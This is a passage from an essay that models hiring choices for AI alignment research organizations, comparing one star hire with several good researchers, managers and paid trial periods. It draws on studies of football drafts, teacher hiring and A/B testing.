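If the correlation between forecast and actual output is 0.4, candidates in the top 1 percent by forecast have about 1.4 times the expected output of those in the top 10 percent. If a top-10-percent candidate costs $300,000, a top-1-percent candidate is worth about $430,000, counting only their own output. In METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advert, the highest pay is 1.8 times the lowest, close to what a correlation of 0.7 would justify.

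The justified ratio depends on sigma. It falls to 1.3 if a year's output has a sigma of only 0.7, as it might once differences in career length are removed. It rises to 1.6 with a sigma of 1.4, in line with the survey of professors by Bertolotti, Myers and Tham. If sigma is 1 and the correlation is 0.4, even the person who looks strongest in a field of 1,100 should produce only about three and a half times the average.

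All of this assumes that the employer could spend the extra money on another good researcher. Some employers cannot. Beth Barnes, for example, described METR as limited by people rather than money. If there is no other suitable candidate, the right comparison is with whatever else the money would buy, and paying far more than 1.4 times as much could be sensible. A grant-funded organization with a long list of good applicants does not have this reason to pay more.

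Employers overpay for top prospects in at least one market where performance is easy to measure. In American professional football, teams take turns picking college players and can trade their picks. Massey and Thaler (2013), in *The Loser's Curse*, used 407 such trades to estimate how much teams valued each pick, then compared this with the chosen players' performance and pay. Teams valued the first pick at about three times the sixteenth. But a player's surplus value, meaning what an experienced player who performed as well would earn minus the player's own pay, rose through most of the first round, and was higher for the last pick of the round than for the first.

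Football teams watch prospects for years and test them for two days, but Massey and Thaler found that the teams predict performance poorly. First-round players started no games in 15.3 percent of their first five seasons, and were chosen for the all-star game in only 12.8 percent. One likely cause is that people make forecasts as extreme as their impressions, when they should adjust them toward the average. The model's formula makes this adjustment automatically. Another cause is the winner's curse, in which many bidders value the same uncertain prospect and the one who overestimates it most tends to win.

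Football's league-wide limit on pay forces every team to choose between one star and several other players. Alignment has no such limit, but a non-profit with a fixed grant faces much the same choice.

### Three ways to spend $1.5 million a year

Suppose an organization with ten researchers receives another $1.5 million a year, enough for five posts at $300,000. It could hire one top-1-percent candidate who demands the whole sum, hire five from the top 10 percent, or hire four of those and a research manager. The comparison uses these assumptions:

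- Sigma is 1 and the correlation is 0.4, so the star should produce 2.7 and the others 1.9 each. The ten existing staff also produce 1.9 each.
- Supervising one new researcher takes a tenth of the time of a senior who produces 3, which costs 0.3. The star needs no supervision.
- The seniors have room for only three more people. Anyone beyond that gets no supervision and produces half as much.
- A manager costs as much as a researcher, makes room for all the new hires, and takes over half of the supervision.
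- The star makes the ten existing staff 5 percent more productive, roughly what studies of stars' colleagues found.

The star then adds 2.7 directly and 0.9 through colleagues, for a total of 3.6. Five good researchers add 6.7, because two of them work without supervision. Four researchers and a manager add 7.0.

| People the seniors have room to supervise | One star | Five good researchers | Four good researchers and a manager |
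|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Mentoring capacity decides between the second and third plans. An organization whose seniors can mentor four or more newcomers should hire another researcher, and one with less room should hire the manager. The choice is close enough for smaller details to matter. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety* advert offered $100,000 to $145,000, about half a researcher's salary or less. With a manager at $145,000, the third plan could also pay for half of another researcher and would add about 7.8. A manager costing a full researcher's salary would do slightly better if they also made the ten existing staff 5 percent more productive. MATS describes the job as accelerating and guiding researchers, so a manager could plausibly help people who are already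 productive.

At this price, the four researchers with a manager remain a better choice than the star even with better prediction, because better prediction improves those hires too. With perfect foresight, they would add about 15 and the star about 10. The two options would come close only if the employer had perfect foresight and sigma were 1.5.

Larger spillovers could reverse the ranking, but only in a large or closely connected team. With a spillover of 5 percent per colleague, the star would need 45 colleagues to match the third plan. With 17 percent, the loss suffered by coauthors who worked on topics closest to the star's, 13 colleagues would be enough. These figures don't count the research time the star gives up to help.

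The star's price matters most. The table below shows how many $300,000 posts the star is worth as each consideration is added.

| What the employer counts | Posts the star is worth | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Own output only | 1.4 | $430,000 |
| Also, no supervision needed | 1.7 | $510,000 |
| Also, 5% gain for ten colleagues | 2.3 | $690,000 |
| Also, seniors have room for only three newcomers | 2.9 | $875,000 |

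If the star would accept $600,000, the organization could hire the star and three good researchers for the same $1.5 million. That adds 8.4, more than any of the three plans when the seniors can supervise three people. A star at a moderate salary is a good hire partly because they are assumed to need no supervision, which is scarce. That assumption is worth checking, since a brilliant 25-year-old might need as much supervision as anyone.

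Like the ten random hires earlier, the five researchers are also the better choice if one great result matters more than many ordinary ones. The best of the five has an expected output of about 4.4, compared with 2.7 for the star, before allowing for supervision. At this price, the star is the better choice mainly for an organization that lacks research taste and can recognize it in the candidate.

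### Trying people before choosing

The employer can also pay to learn more about candidates before it commits. The paid work tests in METR's *Senior Software Engineer* advert are a small example. A larger version would give short trials to more people than the organization can keep.

MATS scheduled its autumn 2026 program for ten weeks and offered each fellow a $5,000 monthly stipend and $8,000 a month for computing. A trial on those terms costs about $30,000 a person before housing and meals, so ten trials cost about as much as one $300,000 post for a year.

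Suppose the organization uses the money for one of its five posts in the first year to run ten such trials with people whose forecasts are in the top 10 percent. The trials raise the correlation between its judgement and later output from 0.4 to 0.6, and it keeps the best four people. Each of the four should produce 2.7, as much as the star hired without a trial. From the second year, the money for the fifth post pays for a manager.

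The trials use a tenth of a senior's time for each person, which comes to about 0.6 in lost research. An organization with room for three newcomers could not supervise ten at once, so a fellowship would have to find mentors elsewhere, and those mentors would still give up the time. If each of the six people who are not kept gives up a job for the trial and needs three months to find another, the field also loses about 3.6.

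| | First year | Each later year | Three-year total | After subtracting work lost by people not kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four good researchers and a manager | 7.0 | 7.0 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Ten trials, keep the best four | 6.4 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 23.2 |

The staged plan does slightly worse at first because it hires later and has no manager, but it does much better after that. The time lost by people who leave cancels more than half of its gain, though the organization's accounts don't include this loss. An employer could reduce the loss by letting people take leave from their jobs, paying them while they look for work, and giving them a frank reference that others will trust.

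Two things could cancel the gain. First, MATS's interviewees doubted that three months was long enough to judge independence, and if the trials raise the correlation only to 0.5, the staged plan does no better than the other plan once the loss to people who leave is subtracted. Second, the people who do best in trials are also the easiest for AI companies to poach. If the best two left after the first year and the organization replaced them with untested researchers from the top 10 percent, its three-year total would fall to about 21.5.

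The fullest study of this kind of hiring is about schoolteachers. *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information* (Staiger and Rockoff, 2010) starts from evidence that school principals can barely tell which applicants will teach well. When Los Angeles nearly tripled its hiring of elementary teachers in 1997, the new teachers were no worse than those it had hired in the years just before. A year of pupils' test scores is a better guide, correlating at about 0.63 with a teacher's lasting effect. In the paper's simulation, the best policy was to hire freely and dismiss about 80 percent of new teachers after one year.

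That figure stayed above 70 percent when Staiger and Rockoff halved the reliability of the test scores, doubled turnover among experienced teachers, or allowed for good teachers helping their colleagues. Adding a pre-hire score that had a correlation of about 0.45 with true performance, close to the value assumed here, doubled the gain. So an organization that invests in either screening or trials still has reason to invest in the other.

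Their simulation also helps show how long a trial contract should last. Letting principals wait a second year before deciding about borderline teachers raised the average gain in pupils' scores from 0.080 to 0.095 standard deviations. Making them keep every teacher for two years lowered it from 0.080 to 0.075. An alignment employer would do better with a short contract that it can extend in doubtful cases than with a fixed two-year term for everyone.

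But teachers in the simulation could stay for up to 30 years, so the benefits of a good choice had a long time to accumulate. The strict policy did slightly worse than a lenient one for the first two years and took about ten years to approach its full benefit. Someone who thinks most of alignment's important work will happen in the next three years should want trials much shorter than a school year and keep more of the people they try out.

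Rothstein (2013) objected that the simulation assumes schools can replace any number of teachers without affecting the quality of applicants or the salary they must pay. Staiger and Rockoff did consider pay, and argued that even doubling salaries would not cancel the benefit. The objection is stronger for alignment, because established scientists are unlikely to leave secure jobs for a ten-week trial with a 60 percent chance of rejection. An employer that relies on trials may therefore get weaker applicants and never notice. It could offer established scientists a longer contract from the start, since their records already provide much of the information a trial would.

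Research on product testing can help an organization choose between a few long trials and many short ones. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) studied how companies should divide a limited number of users among tests of new product features. The answer depends on whether most of the benefit comes from typical features or from rare large successes, which even small tests can detect. As *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarizes, firms should run many small tests instead of a few powerful ones if quality has a fat tail.

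The same holds in the hiring example. For the price of ten ten-week trials, an organization could run 25 four-week trials. If it learns about candidates at a steady rate, each short trial raises the correlation only to about 0.5, but the four people it keeps out of 25 should produce 3.0 each, compared with 2.7 for four out of ten. It may not learn at a steady rate, though, particularly about research taste. It would also reject 21 people instead of six. If all 21 had left jobs and needed three months to find others, their lost work would exceed the organization's gain. Four-week trials make sense mainly for people who can return to what they were doing.

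### What the model leaves out

A log-normal model of output excludes negative values, but alignment research can do harm. A researcher might publish a method that mainly makes models more capable, or a reassuring but wrong result. If one good hire in 20 did damage equal to ten average researchers' yearly output, the expected value of each hire would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3. A group of five would have a 23 percent chance of including at least one such person. Hiring a single star carries less of this risk, but a star who takes a harmful direction is likely to draw more people into it.

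The model also leaves out whether applicants care about the organization's purpose. Suppose half of the strong applicants would drift towards other work once hired, regardless of their research ability. An employer that screened them out would have to accept people from the top 20 percent to fill the same number of posts, and expected output per hire would fall from 1.9 to 1.65. That is a small loss in exchange for staff who stay on the problem. A long trial helps with this screening too, since it shows what people choose to work on.

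The model weights all output equally, regardless of research agenda, so it undervalues any researcher, star or not, who brings an agenda the field lacks.

Finally, the model assumes that each employer has its own pool of applicants, unaffected by other employers' hiring. *Recruiting Talent* (Board, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Sadzik, 2020) models a market in which employers that are better at screening pay more, attract applicants first, and leave a weaker pool for everyone else. Suppose 400 people apply, 100 of them excellent, and a test passes everyone excellent but rejects half of the rest. Of the 250 who pass, 40 percent are excellent. If the best-paying employer hires 100 of them, 40 of whom are excellent, then 60 excellent people remain among the other 300 applicants. If a second employer gives those 300 an equally good test whose mistakes are independent of the first test's, only a third of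 those who pass will be excellent.

A non-profit that hires after the AI companies should therefore expect its top 1 percent to produce less than 2.7. Board and colleagues also found that the best employers can keep their advantage, because talented staff are better at recognizing talent. In their model, the industry would select more talented people overall if the employers that are worst at screening applicants paid the most and chose first.
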